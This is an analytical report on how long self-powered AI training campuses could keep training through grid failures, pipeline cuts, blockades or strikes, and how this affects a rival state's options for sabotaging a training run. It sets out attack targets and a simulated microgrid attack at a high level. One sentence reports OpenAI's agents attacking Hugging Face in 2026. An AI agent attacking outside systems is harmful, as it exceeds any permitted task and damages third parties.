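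Orders for new reactors on a data center's own land are much smaller so far. In 2025 the data center company Equinix placed an advance order for 20 microreactors from Radiant, a California startup. Each would produce about 1 MW, so all 20 would supply about 2% of the power for a gigawatt campus.

### What a reactor does when it loses the grid

US licensing rules assume that a reactor will need electricity from outside. General Design Criterion 17, part of the NRC's regulations, requires two physically independent circuits from the transmission network as well as an emergency supply on site. The reason is decay heat. A shutdown ends the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps releasing heat. If a reactor has run for T seconds, a standard approximation for the fraction of full thermal power that remains t seconds after shutdown is

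0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

A reactor that generates 1,200 MW of electricity produces about 3,600 MW of heat. If it shuts down after running for a year, it still produces an estimated 230 MW of heat after one second, 39 MW after an hour and 17 MW after a day. In most existing plants, pumps have to carry that heat away, and the pumps need electricity.

When the grid connection fails, the generator has nowhere to send its output. Valves cut off the steam to keep the turbine from spinning too fast. At most US plants the turbine then trips and the control rods drop into the core, which shuts the reactor down within seconds. The main coolant pumps lose power and slow to a stop. Batteries keep the instruments running during the roughly ten seconds that the emergency diesel generators take to start. The diesels then power the safety equipment.

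The plant's backup diesel generators typically have about a week's fuel. Each supplies only a few megawatts, so they could not run a large data center even if the plant's operators were willing to share their power. Their failure can be disastrous, as at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant's grid connection, a tsunami flooded most of the diesels, and three cores melted.

Duane Arnold lost grid power in August 2020, when a windstorm brought down its transmission lines. The reactor shut down automatically, and its diesel generators ran until the next day. According to KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*, the owner had planned to close the plant that October and, because of the damage, never restarted it. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told KSL that most US plants were designed for the natural disasters of an earlier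 era, while extreme weather is becoming more frequent and severe.

### Could the plant carry only the data center?

Some reactors can keep running when they lose the grid by cutting their output and powering only their own equipment, which takes roughly 5% of their normal output. This is called house-load operation. A reactor can't reduce its heat as quickly as the turbine sheds load, so the plant has to send the surplus steam past the turbine into the condenser. French operators design for this and test it.

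The August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario showed how much a plant's design matters. Nine US reactors shut down automatically, but four Canadian reactors, three at Bruce and one at Darlington, kept running while disconnected from the grid and could reconnect within hours.

A data center next door would make the transition easier in one respect by giving the generators a load to supply. If Amazon's campus were using 1,200 MW when the grid failed, Comanche Peak would have to shed half its output instead of about 95%. Some pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, have enough steam bypass capacity to handle a drop of that size.

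US reactors normally run at constant full power and leave other plants to balance the grid, but an isolated plant would have to follow every change in the campus's demand. A 100 MW jump in training load would make the frequency of 2,400 MW of generators fall at about 0.3 Hz per second, according to the frequency formula in the section on gas plants and assuming an H of four seconds. Large batteries could absorb such jumps, as they do at gas-powered sites. Without them, the plant's protection system might shut down both reactors.

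The operating license also limits how long a plant can run without the grid. The NRC's standard limits for pressurized-water reactors give the operator 24 hours to restore at least one grid circuit if both have failed, then six hours to shut the reactor down. So a plant that kept its data center running through a blackout would still have to shut down after about 30 hours. The NRC can relax such limits in an emergency, and a government at war might ask it to. A rival therefore couldn't rely on the license to stop the plant, though the operators would be running it without the grid during a war, and US plants don't normally run that way.

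Once shut down, the reactors generally need outside power to restart, because their pumps draw tens of megawatts before the generator produces any electricity. A new diesel or gas plant big enough to restart them could supply that power, but the campus would then rely on fossil fuel in a crisis.

If the campus used 1,200 MW, Comanche Peak would have a capacity ratio of 2.0, higher than that of any gas plant compared earlier. In a grid failure, however, both reactors would probably shut down, because they need a healthy grid to keep running, and the data center would be left with whatever backup it had. A gas plant with the right controls could carry on. An analyst who looked only at the capacity ratio would therefore mistake Comanche Peak for the most independent of these plants.

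### Federal rules on the PJM grid

Co-location worries regulators because it takes a plant's output away from other customers and may let a data center avoid paying for a grid it still needs when the plant stops. The issue became urgent in PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. By November 2024, developers had requested studies there for nearly 8.5 GW of co-located data centers and other large loads, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM*.

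FERC opened a review in February 2025. In December it found PJM's rules unjust and unreasonable because they were not clear enough about the terms for co-located customers and the plants that serve them. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025), FERC ordered PJM to write terms for power plants that want to serve a co-located customer and to clarify how new plants could connect for that purpose. PJM also had to offer three new kinds of transmission service, one of which every such customer must take.

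One service is temporary, and PJM can interrupt it while building the necessary grid upgrades. The other two let a customer reserve a fixed amount of grid power, with or without a guarantee that it will be available. Baker Botts' *FERC Issues Order Providing Guidance for Co-Locating Power Plants With Data Centers* explains that the charge depends on the customer's net withdrawals from the grid. A campus that gets most of its power from the neighboring plant can therefore pay for less transmission. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location* (2025), FERC wanted options for customers "willing and able to limit their use" of the grid.

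A campus that sits beside a reactor and reserves only a little grid power is like the plant-led site with a limited import connection in the first section's table, except that grid trouble can also shut down the reactor. The tariff charges less for this service, which encourages developers to buy backup generators. A foreign analyst might see the generators without knowing about the tariff.

In June 2026, FERC accepted terms for the three services but rejected part of PJM's filing and ordered more revisions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

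### The Texas 30-minute condition

The Texas rules deal more directly with emergencies. Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT disconnect large customers when the grid is under stress. It also requires a review when such a customer wants to co-locate with a power plant that joined the grid before September 1, 2025. ERCOT has 120 days to study the proposal, and the Public Utility Commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions, according to the law firm White & Case.

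The 30-minute condition on the Freestone County gas plant also applies to the other early approval, a 265 MW data center beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County. According to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026), ERCOT first warns the plant and the data center that power supply may become tight. The 30 minutes begin only if ERCOT then instructs them to act, and it later tells them when they can return to normal.

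White & Case adds that the data center must be technically able to cut its consumption entirely and gets no compensation for doing so. The commission approved another project in July 2026. In that order, it asked ERCOT to give 60 minutes' notice "when practicable" and allowed the operator to volunteer to respond within 10 minutes, according to Utility Dive.

ERCOT and the commission's staff have recommended approving Amazon's plan at Comanche Peak with the same 30-minute cutoff, according to Energy News Beat. They estimate that the plan would reduce the grid's reserve margin by less than one percentage point, though some local comments still cite an earlier figure of 2.54%. By ERCOT's rule of thumb, 1,200 MW is still enough for about 300,000 homes at peak hours, so ERCOT would have good reason to call on it in a shortage.

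An adversary could cut the campus off from the reactors without attacking them. An attack elsewhere that left Texas short of power could lead ERCOT to order this, and Amazon would have 30 minutes to cut its load or start its own generators. If the attack brought down the whole grid, the reactors would probably shut down on their own. Either way, the campus could keep training only on its backup supply.

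The analyst Talley told Utility Dive that these projects would need resources that could carry the load off-grid for longer than a short interruption. He called this an "untested assumption" and named Comanche Peak as the case to watch. If he is right, the regulation that gives the state control over co-located sites will also make those sites better able to run without the grid.

The condition does not apply to new plants. In *ERCOT Update*, Vegas (2026) told a Texas Senate committee that a generator coming online now with a co-located customer would not face the same outcome. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's connection process, though it may still have to register with the commission, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). By June 2026 ERCOT was tracking more than 438 GW of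 connection requests, nearly double the November 2025 figure. A developer can avoid both that queue and the curtailment rule by building a new plant, which today usually means gas.

### Small reactors that could run alone

Many small modular reactors are designed to remove decay heat by natural circulation or conduction, so they can stay safe without powered pumps. This avoids the main reason for requiring grid power. In 2018 the NRC accepted that NuScale's reactor, a small version of today's water-cooled designs, needs no safety-grade electricity supply. NuScale advertises that its plants can run disconnected from the grid and start without outside power. Each plant would have several 77 MW modules that refuel one at a time, so the others could keep generating.

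Microreactor companies claim much longer intervals between refueling, which would let an isolated site run for longer. Westinghouse claims at least eight years for its 5 MW eVinci, and Radiant about five for its 1 MW Kaleidos. Oklo claims ten years or more for its larger Aurora, which would produce up to 75 MW. These are design goals, since none of the three has yet run a commercial reactor of this kind.

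The reactors' low output is a practical limit. Supplying 1,000 MW would take 200 eVinci units, 14 Auroras or 13 NuScale modules, not counting spares. The best-known projects are also at an early stage, and the companies have often pushed back their dates.

| Company and first project | Electrical output | Refueling | Licensing milestone | Company's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos, Hermes 2, Tennessee | up to 50 MW | while running | construction permit, November 2024 | 2030 |
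| X-energy, Long Mott, Texas | four units of 80 MW | while running | NRC accepted construction application, May 2025 | early 2030s |
| Oklo, Aurora, Idaho | up to 75 MW | ten years or more | NRC denied first application, January 2022; moved to Energy Department route in 2025 | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| TerraPower, Natrium, Wyoming | 345 MW, or 500 MW for a few hours from stored heat | every 18–24 months | NRC staff finished safety review, December 2025 | about 2030 |

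A company needs an operating license as well as a construction permit to run a reactor. None of the four first projects had an operating license at the end of 2025.

Technology companies have deals with all four developers, but most of the power would still travel over the grid. Google agreed in 2024 to support 500 MW of Kairos reactors by 2035, and the Tennessee Valley Authority will buy the output of Hermes 2 for the grid that serves Google's data centers. Amazon has invested in X-energy and is backing reactors for a public utility in Washington State. X-energy's first project is an on-site plant, but it would supply electricity and steam to a Dow chemical plant.

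Meta signed agreements with TerraPower and Oklo in January 2026. TerraPower could build up to eight reactors for Meta, the first two as early as 2032, and Oklo plans a 1.2 GW campus in Ohio. Oklo also has a nonbinding agreement to supply the data center company Switch with up to 12 GW by 2044. Oklo's business model would allow reactors beside a customer's buildings, so its deals are the most likely to become independent power for AI, though they are also among the least certain.

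### Fuel for the new reactors

All four designs in the table need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Today's reactors use fuel with less than 5%. Tenex, a Russian state company, was the only commercial supplier of HALEU when the companies planned their first plants. In December 2022 TerraPower said the loss of that supply would delay its Wyoming plant by at least two years. Congress banned Russian uranium imports in 2024, with waivers possible until 2028.

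American production is still small. Centrus, which runs an enrichment plant in Piketon, Ohio, had made about 900 kg of HALEU by mid-2025. For comparison, the annual fuel use of a gigawatt of reactors, in tonnes, is

365 ÷ (efficiency × burnup)

where burnup is the heat that each tonne of fuel produces, in gigawatt-days. X-energy's design turns about 40% of its heat into electricity and has a burnup of about 165. A gigawatt of these reactors would therefore use about 5.5 tonnes a year, and everything Centrus had made would last it two or three months. The first loads of fuel would be a further demand.

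In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion to three companies to expand enrichment, two of them for HALEU. Oklo has an allocation of about five tonnes of material recovered from an old government reactor, which should be enough for its first plant. NuScale can use ordinary low-enriched fuel, which gives it an advantage if HALEU production grows slowly.

A large AI campus that runs on small reactors alone is unlikely before the 2030s. A rival can learn more from today's reactor announcements about a company's long-term hopes than about its ability to keep training models through a crisis in the next few years.

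### Russia and China

Rosenergoatom, the state company that runs Russia's nuclear plants, built a data center next to its Kalinin plant in the late 2010s, before the AI boom. The data center's capacity of about 48 MW is small by current AI standards, and the Kalinin plant is a conventional one that supplies the public grid.

Russia also has the best working example of small reactors on an isolated network. Since 2020 the *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating plant with two 35 MW reactors, has supplied power to the Arctic port of Pevek, which is not connected to the national grid. The plant shows that small reactors can serve an isolated area for years, but it doesn't show that a reactor could follow an AI training load, because other plants share the network and its customers are towns and mines.

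China's small reactors are further along than America's. Its HTR-PM plant in Shandong, which has a pebble-bed core like X-energy's, entered commercial operation in December 2023 and can produce about 200 MW. The Linglong One on Hainan island, a 125 MW water-cooled reactor that the China National Nuclear Corporation began building in 2021, was in testing by late 2025. Both were built to supply the grid, not a computing campus.

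## How long a site could keep training when cut off

A site that loses its outside supplies keeps running until it exhausts the first thing it can't do without. Its endurance, in days, is therefore

E = the smallest value of Sᵢ ÷ uᵢ

where Sᵢ is the site's stock of an input i and uᵢ is the amount it uses in a day. The inputs are fuel, cooling water, spare parts, replacement chips, staff and network links. A site with 30 days of fuel, 90 days of engine oil and five days of cooling water has an endurance of five days, and a second fuel tank would not lengthen it.

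If some deliveries still get through, uᵢ is the daily use minus the daily deliveries. If one fuel can replace another, as diesel can replace gas in some machines, the number of days each would last can be added together. Daily use also depends on the load, so an endurance figure means little unless the load is given.

### Fuel for a gigawatt

A site with a total load of 1 GW, including cooling, uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. Engines and simple gas turbines burn roughly 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need 216 billion Btu a day. At about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, that is about 210 million cubic feet of pipeline gas. The gas contract that Holbrook and colleagues describe works out to about 200 million. Fuel cells would need about 140–160 million cubic feet a day, because they use only 6,000–7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, according to Pandey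 and colleagues.

Gas shrinks about 600-fold when cooled into liquefied natural gas (LNG), so the daily supply is about 10,000 cubic meters of liquid. A month would take 300,000 cubic meters, or roughly two of the large tanks at an import terminal. Road tankers hold about 40 cubic meters each, so supplying the site by truck would take 250 deliveries a day, or about one every six minutes.

Diesel is more compact, and its tanks need no refrigeration. At the same efficiency, a 1 GW site would burn about 1.6 million gallons a day, so a month's supply would fill about 180,000 cubic meters. Batteries are far less practical because the site would use 24,000 MWh a day. The 678 MWh of batteries that Williams plans for Meta's plant in Bowling Green would run the site for about 40 minutes.

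A conventional reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity uses only about 60 kg of uranium fuel a day for the same output. Operators usually refuel every 18–24 months, so on a random day a reactor has 9–12 months of fuel left on average.

The stocks below are typical sizes, not those of a particular site.

| Source | Daily use at 1 GW | Example of a stock | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
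| Gas already in the pipe | 210 million cubic feet | 20 miles of 24-inch pipe, about 25 million cubic feet | under 3 hours |
| LNG | 10,000 cubic meters | one 180,000-cubic-meter tank | 18 days |
| Diesel | 1.6 million gallons | 3.2 million gallons, a common two-day reserve | 2 days |
| Batteries | 24,000 MWh | 2,000–4,000 MWh | 2–4 hours |
| Large reactor | 60 kg of uranium fuel | one core, halfway between refuelings | 9–12 months |

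The first row is optimistic because the plant's machines stop when the pipe's pressure falls too low, well before the pipe is empty. The last row holds only while the public grid is working. If the grid fails, a US reactor's license allows about 30 hours of operation, even if the reactor keeps running when the grid fails.

A training run may need only part of a campus. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Texas site, its largest run up to then, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Assuming 2.5 kW per chip, including networking and cooling, a run on 100,000 chips takes about 250 MW. If the operator of a 1 GW campus switched off everything else, it could make enough fuel for 30 days at full load last about 120 days. That would mean turning away paying customers, which a company would hate to do in peacetime but a government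 might order in a crisis.

### Water, parts, chips, people and links

Cooling water can run out before fuel does. Evaporating a liter of water carries away about 0.67 kWh of heat, so a 1 GW site that relied entirely on evaporation would use about 36,000 cubic meters a day. That is more than three times the volume of LNG it would burn, and few sites could store a month's supply of water. A site with its own wells or a nearby lake would be safer than one on a town supply. Many newer data centers instead circulate coolant in closed loops and use fans to remove the heat, which takes more electricity but very little water.

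The power plant also uses water. As Holbrook and colleagues explain, engines with radiators use very little, while some turbines need a constant supply of water or steam to limit their nitrogen oxide emissions. The Pratt & Whitney FT8 MOBILEPAC, a truck-mounted turbine, is one of them. A combined-cycle plant with wet cooling also loses water through evaporation.

Spare parts would usually last longer. Engines running around the clock can go more than two years between partial overhauls, but they may need routine servicing, including filters, oil and spark plugs, every 12 weeks. Operators can easily store three months of filters, so parts are unlikely to limit training in a short crisis unless a major component fails. A failed transformer is harder to replace than a failed engine, since the site may have only a few transformers and new ones are scarce.

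Chips wear out slowly too. If 5% of a site's chips failed permanently every year and nobody could replace them, the site would lose about 0.4% of its computing capacity in a month. Published failure rates for large clusters are much higher, but a restart or repair can fix most of those failures.

A training run needs few people to watch it. The AI company Reflection kept two engineers on call at any time while it trained its first open model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the reinforcement learning stage, when the model practiced tasks and learned from the results, the company's software automatically resolved 89 of the 99 recorded failures. Keeping a large fleet of generators in service takes many more people. Some suppliers, including Bloom Energy, do most of the maintenance with their own staff, who would need to reach the site.

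A training run on one campus doesn't need the internet to do its calculations. The 23.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) that Reflection used for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, would fit on roughly 100 terabytes of on-site storage. But the software around the run may depend on outside services. One of Reflection's runs crashed when the login credentials its programs used to access other systems expired. Its engineers also stored measurements in an outside cloud and used commercial monitoring services. A site whose staff had prepared for isolation could probably work around such dependencies, but an unprepared site might stop within hours even with full fuel tanks. Reinforcement learning depends more on the network than pretraining does, because practice tasks such as web search need a connection or a stored substitute.

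### How long a training run takes

Whether 10 or 100 days of training is a long time depends on how many days a developer needs to train a model. The research institute Epoch AI lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects an economic limit, with a central estimate of 8.6 months and a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Beyond that point, a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and might still finish sooner. If the past trend continues, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

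The newer runs with published lengths are much shorter. Reflection pretrained its model, Beam, in 21.9 days and then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 chips. Lockwood infers from Microsoft's technical report that pretraining MAI-Base-1 took about 510 hours, or 21 days, on 8,192 chips. Both projects were much smaller than Astra, for which OpenAI has not announced a training time. The blogger alby13 (2026) reports that Elon Musk has claimed that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model at Colossus 2 takes about two months. This is a company owner's remark, not a measurement, but it fits the one-to-three-month range of most other large runs.

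Powering a one-gigawatt site through a 50-day project like Beam's would take 500,000 cubic meters of LNG, or about three large tanks. A 90-day run would take five tanks and a nine-month run about 15. Storage on that scale is typical of national import terminals, and a rival would notice it beside a data center. A small project, such as a run on Beam's 10,500 chips, would be much easier to supply. It would draw about 26 MW, and six or seven LNG trucks a day could keep it going.

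The amount of computing a site can do in a day has also grown quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs as large as GPT-4's in a month. He expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. If that site could keep training for ten days after being cut off, it could complete about 75 such runs. A rival that measured endurance only in days would miss this growth, though a run the size of GPT-4's no longer gives anyone a lead.

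### How a run resumes after an outage

A power cut stops a training run without erasing it. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and everything else the run needs to continue, such as its place in the training data. When power returns, operators restart and test the machines, load the latest checkpoint and repeat whatever work came after it. On average, the time lost is about

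L = D + c ÷ 2 + r

where D is the length of the outage, c is the time between checkpoints and r is the time it takes to restart. If a site saves a checkpoint every hour and needs an hour to restart, a one-day outage costs about 25 and a half hours. A ten-minute outage costs about 100 minutes, ten times its length. In a long outage, the checkpoints and the restart hardly matter, and the run simply finishes later.

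In published measurements, restarting and repeating lost work takes from minutes to about an hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 55-day pretraining project on 504 chips. Each failure took an average of 0.98 hours, totaling 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of the 55 days. Loading the checkpoint and data took 33 minutes on average, while the storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum speed.

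Larger clusters fail more often, so their engineers have had to make restarts routine. *Leto* (2026), a study of faster recovery methods, cites a projection that a job on 131,072 chips would suffer a failure every 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes. Recovery took 88 seconds in a test on 64 chips. Even at that speed, recovery would take up about 10.6% of the larger job's time, and it would probably be slower on that many chips. Developers who can recover quickly from these failures have also solved much of the problem of surviving a blackout.

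Reflection finished its model despite several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable. It saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint every 250 steps during pretraining. In reinforcement learning it saved 14.5 terabytes every two steps, so if the part of the system that updates the model crashed, Reflection had to repeat at most two steps. In one restart the company measured, loading the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed step.

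Training can also survive longer interruptions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted the large run on August 28.

Some training can also continue on less power. About 80% of the computers in Reflection's reinforcement learning run were generating attempts at tasks, and the rest were updating the model. Microsoft's largest run of this kind had a similar split, with 4,096 chips generating and 768 learning. If a site had to use less power, its operators could turn off some of the machines generating attempts and train more slowly. Pretraining is less flexible because all the chips work in step, so a developer would have to stop and restart on fewer of them. Microsoft halved its chip count for the last stage of training MAI-Base-1, which suggests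 that restarting on fewer chips is practical if engineers have planned for it.

### When the grid fails

On-site gas power handles a blackout better than any other kind of cut-off. A suitable plant can power the whole site, so the training run need not stop. If the switch to island operation fails and the site loses power, the run loses only the time it takes to restart the plant and the computers, even if the blackout lasts longer. A campus next to a large conventional reactor would probably lose grid and reactor power at once.

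Fuel is likely to be the first problem for a gas-powered site, since gas fields, processing plants and some pipeline compressors run on grid electricity. During a winter storm in February 2021, power cuts in Texas shut down gas facilities, which left power plants short of fuel and made the blackouts worse. Town water pumps and telephone exchanges also depend on the grid and have limited backup.

How long the site could keep training in a blackout depends on how long the gas network can work without the grid. A blackout lasting a few hours would barely affect a self-powered campus. If an attacker destroyed large transformers and blacked out a region for weeks, the campus might have to rely on stored fuel.

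### When the pipeline stops

An off-grid gas campus is much worse off when its pipeline stops delivering gas. The gas left in 20 miles of pipe would last less than three hours, by the estimate above. If the site has no other supply, its generators then stop, however many spare units it has.

Pipeline stoppages can last longer than that. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut its fuel pipeline, which supplies much of the US East Coast, for five days. Colonial carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel rather than natural gas, so the case is only a rough guide to how long a gas stoppage might last. A 1 GW site would need 50,000 cubic meters of LNG or 8 million gallons of diesel to run for five days.

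A second pipeline or stored fuel would keep the site running if its main gas supply were cut. Holbrook and colleagues also describe suppliers such as VoltaGrid trucking in compressed gas until a pipeline is ready. Backup plants are often smaller than the main one. For example, Pandey and colleagues describe Nexus Datacenter's application for an air permit covering 613 MW of gas engines and 152 MW of diesel generators. If the gas stopped, the diesels could supply about a quarter of the gas engines' output until their fuel ran out.

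A large grid connection is the best protection against a pipeline failure, because the campus can import its full load while engineers repair the pipe. But the same failure may leave the grid short of power, since gas plants generate roughly 40% of US electricity and a major pipeline may serve several of them. A Texas campus that switched to the grid then would need up to a gigawatt just when ERCOT might be using its authority to disconnect large customers.

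### Under a naval blockade

A blockade works slowly on a country that produces its own gas. The United States produces over 100 billion cubic feet a day, and a 1 GW campus would use about 0.2% of that. The country is also the world's largest LNG exporter, so if tankers could not sail, more gas would be left for domestic customers. An American campus that already had its pipeline and chips when the blockade began could keep training for many months.

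New chips would run short first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a blockade of Taiwan would halt much of the expansion of American data centers even if the United States itself were not blockaded. Existing clusters would keep working but would slowly lose capacity as chips failed. A developer could therefore finish a training run it had already started but might not be able to start a much larger one.

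China could use export controls to restrict the yttrium used in turbine blades without a blockade. Pandey and colleagues list rhenium, cobalt, tantalum and tungsten among the blades' other metals. Turbine owners usually replace or refurbish the hottest parts after about 25,000 hours, or roughly three years of continuous running, so a shortage would affect plants under construction long before it stopped most existing ones.

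Some turbine suppliers replace a machine's entire core when it is due for major service, so a few stored cores could delay the effects of mineral controls for years. Piston engines run at lower temperatures than turbines and need nickel and cobalt alloys mainly in their pistons, combustion chambers and turbochargers, so sites that use them are less exposed to these controls.

In a country that imports its gas, a blockade could stop the power plant itself. Taiwan gets more than 40% of its electricity from gas, nearly all of it imported as LNG, and has kept only about 11 days' supply in reserve. Its last nuclear reactor closed in 2025. Taiwan imports a little over 20 million tonnes of LNG a year, or about 130,000 cubic meters a day, so 11 days' supply is about 1.4 million cubic meters.

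The same reserve could run one 1 GW data center for about 140 days if nobody else used any of it. No government would go that far, but it means that how long a campus in an importing country could keep running depends largely on rationing. Generators on the campus would make little difference unless the campus also filled and controlled its own tank, because they would otherwise draw on the same reserve as the public power plants.

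| Country | Source of electricity | What a blockade would cut first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | gas, nuclear, coal and renewables, with domestic gas the largest | new chips, then turbine parts |
| China | mostly domestic coal, with gas supplying only a few percent | imported chips and chipmaking equipment |
| Japan | imported gas and coal, some nuclear and renewables | gas, with reserves of roughly two to three weeks |
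| Taiwan | imported gas and coal, some renewables | gas, with reserves of about 11 days |

The United States and China, the two states most likely to fear each other's AI projects, are the hardest to stop by cutting off fuel at sea. China also receives gas by pipeline from Russia and Central Asia.

Nuclear power is more useful in a blockade than in a blackout. Japan's reactors carry many months of fuel and could keep running as long as the government rationed electricity to keep the grid stable. A data center with a contract for their output would still need high priority under the rationing.

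### After a strike on the site

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power delivery (Fortune, 2026). It said power to a UAE data center was shut down after the impact caused sparks and a fire (Reuters, *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, AWS had to wait for permission before it could safely restore power.

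Generators could not have kept the burning building running, because the power had to stay off. Spare generators help if an attacker hits the transmission line or a few engines, but not if the attacker destroys the cooling system, the switchgear that distributes power or the halls that hold the chips.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew as it learned more. It first expected to restore connections within several hours. It then said recovery would take at least a day, because it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems and coordinate with local authorities, according to 404 Media. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that by March 3 AWS was warning of a prolonged recovery. Two months after the strikes, neither region could support customers' applications and full recovery could take nearly half a year, according to Tech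 Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). That is longer than any of the recent training runs listed above. A campus full of scarce AI chips might take even longer to recover, especially if replacement chips had to come from Taiwan during a war.

The run could survive if the developer had copied a recent checkpoint to another site. A 14.5-terabyte checkpoint like Reflection's would take about 20 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. After the strikes, AWS similarly told its customers to recover from backups in other regions. If an attacker cut the network links first, the developer could not send new checkpoints but would lose only the work done since the last copy.

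The developer would also need a second cluster large enough to continue the run. Whenever Reflection moved work between clusters, it checked statistically that the different hardware had not corrupted the model, and it tested each computer for at least two hours before use. Moving a run would probably take days if a suitable cluster were ready. Otherwise, the developer would have to wait for repairs.

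## What on-site power changes for a state that wants to stop a training run

On-site power prevents a hostile state from stopping a training run by disrupting the public grid. The state could still attack the campus's buildings, computers, power plant or gas pipeline. Some of those attacks would do more damage than before, because an off-grid campus relies on a single plant, often with a single pipeline.

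### Targets that remain

A site's power supply matters most on the middle rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder, where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang place cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers and power plants. It makes little difference on the lower rungs, because a state can steal a model's weights or quietly sabotage a training run wherever the electricity comes from.

The table below compares three kinds of campus, assuming that the on-site plant can run without the grid and that an attacker disables only one target at a time.

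| What the attacker disables | Campus on the grid | Off-grid gas campus | Campus with a full-size gas plant and a full-size grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grid | stops once any backup runs out | runs while gas still arrives | runs while gas still arrives |
| Gas pipeline | runs unless the region's power plants run short of gas | stops within hours, or when stored fuel runs out | switches to the grid |
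| On-site plant or its controls | loses only its backup | stops | switches to the grid |
| Cooling, switchgear or chip halls | stops | stops | stops |
| Training software | run fails or falls behind | run fails or falls behind | run fails or falls behind |

Reliability figures understate how exposed an off-grid campus is to attack, because spare engines don't help if an attack disables the controls or fuel supply they share. Repairs could also take longer. A utility can often route power around a damaged line within days, but a company that loses its engines or turbines may wait more than a year for new ones unless it can rent replacements or buy used ones.

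A private plant may also have weaker defenses against hackers. Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, write in *AI Power Demand Is Remaking Our Energy Ecosystem* (Real Clear Energy, 2025) that federal cybersecurity oversight covers only 10–20% of the US electricity system and that newer energy companies are often naive about national security risks. A plant with no grid connection would probably fall outside the federal rules. Krejsa and Montgomery are more hopeful about newer equipment, which designers can build with modern security. They also write that data centers with behind-the-meter nuclear plants could help the grid recover from an attack.

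On-site power also gives a rival something to obstruct before a campus opens. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models a competition in which each state tries to expand its own supply of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers and to shrink its opponent's. One nonviolent method it describes is to feed local anger at the power and water projects that data centers need. Project Jupiter lost months to a refused pipeline route with no sign of foreign involvement, so a small foreign effort to encourage opposition might cause a long delay. But the model consists of diagrams without numbers, so it can't show how much such a campaign would achieve. The campaign also would not stop a campus that was already running.

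### A simulated attack on a campus's own network

A campus that makes its own power has a small electricity network, or microgrid, whose controls are also a target. In *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack on a microgrid that joined an AI data center to a solar farm, batteries and a grid connection. The attacker had no physical access to the equipment but could change some settings in the solar farm's inverters, which convert its output for the network. The attacker could also send the AI service requests that made the data center use more power.

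Yu and colleagues kept both kinds of interference small. At the operating point they tested, neither made the network unstable alone, but the two together did during certain periods that depended on the solar forecast and the data center's load. During those periods, the network's frequency swung by more than 20% of its normal value, and the swings did not die away. At other times the disturbance stayed limited. An operator who tested the computers and the power equipment separately could miss this weakness.

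Most self-powered AI campuses burn gas, and the inertia of their engines and turbines would help steady the frequency. Fuel cells and batteries connect through inverters, so the simulation's result matters more for a site like Project Jupiter. A campus that only trains models would be hard to disturb through its AI service because it serves no outside customers. The simulation also assumes that the attacker has already reached the inverter controls, which may be the hardest part.

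### Fewer mild options

A state that can quietly interrupt a rival's training run has an option between letting it finish and going to war. On-site power is arguably destabilizing because it makes that option harder to use. If cutting off the electricity no longer works, a frightened government may have to choose between accepting the run and bombing the campus. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) makes a related point about sabotage in general, suggesting that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

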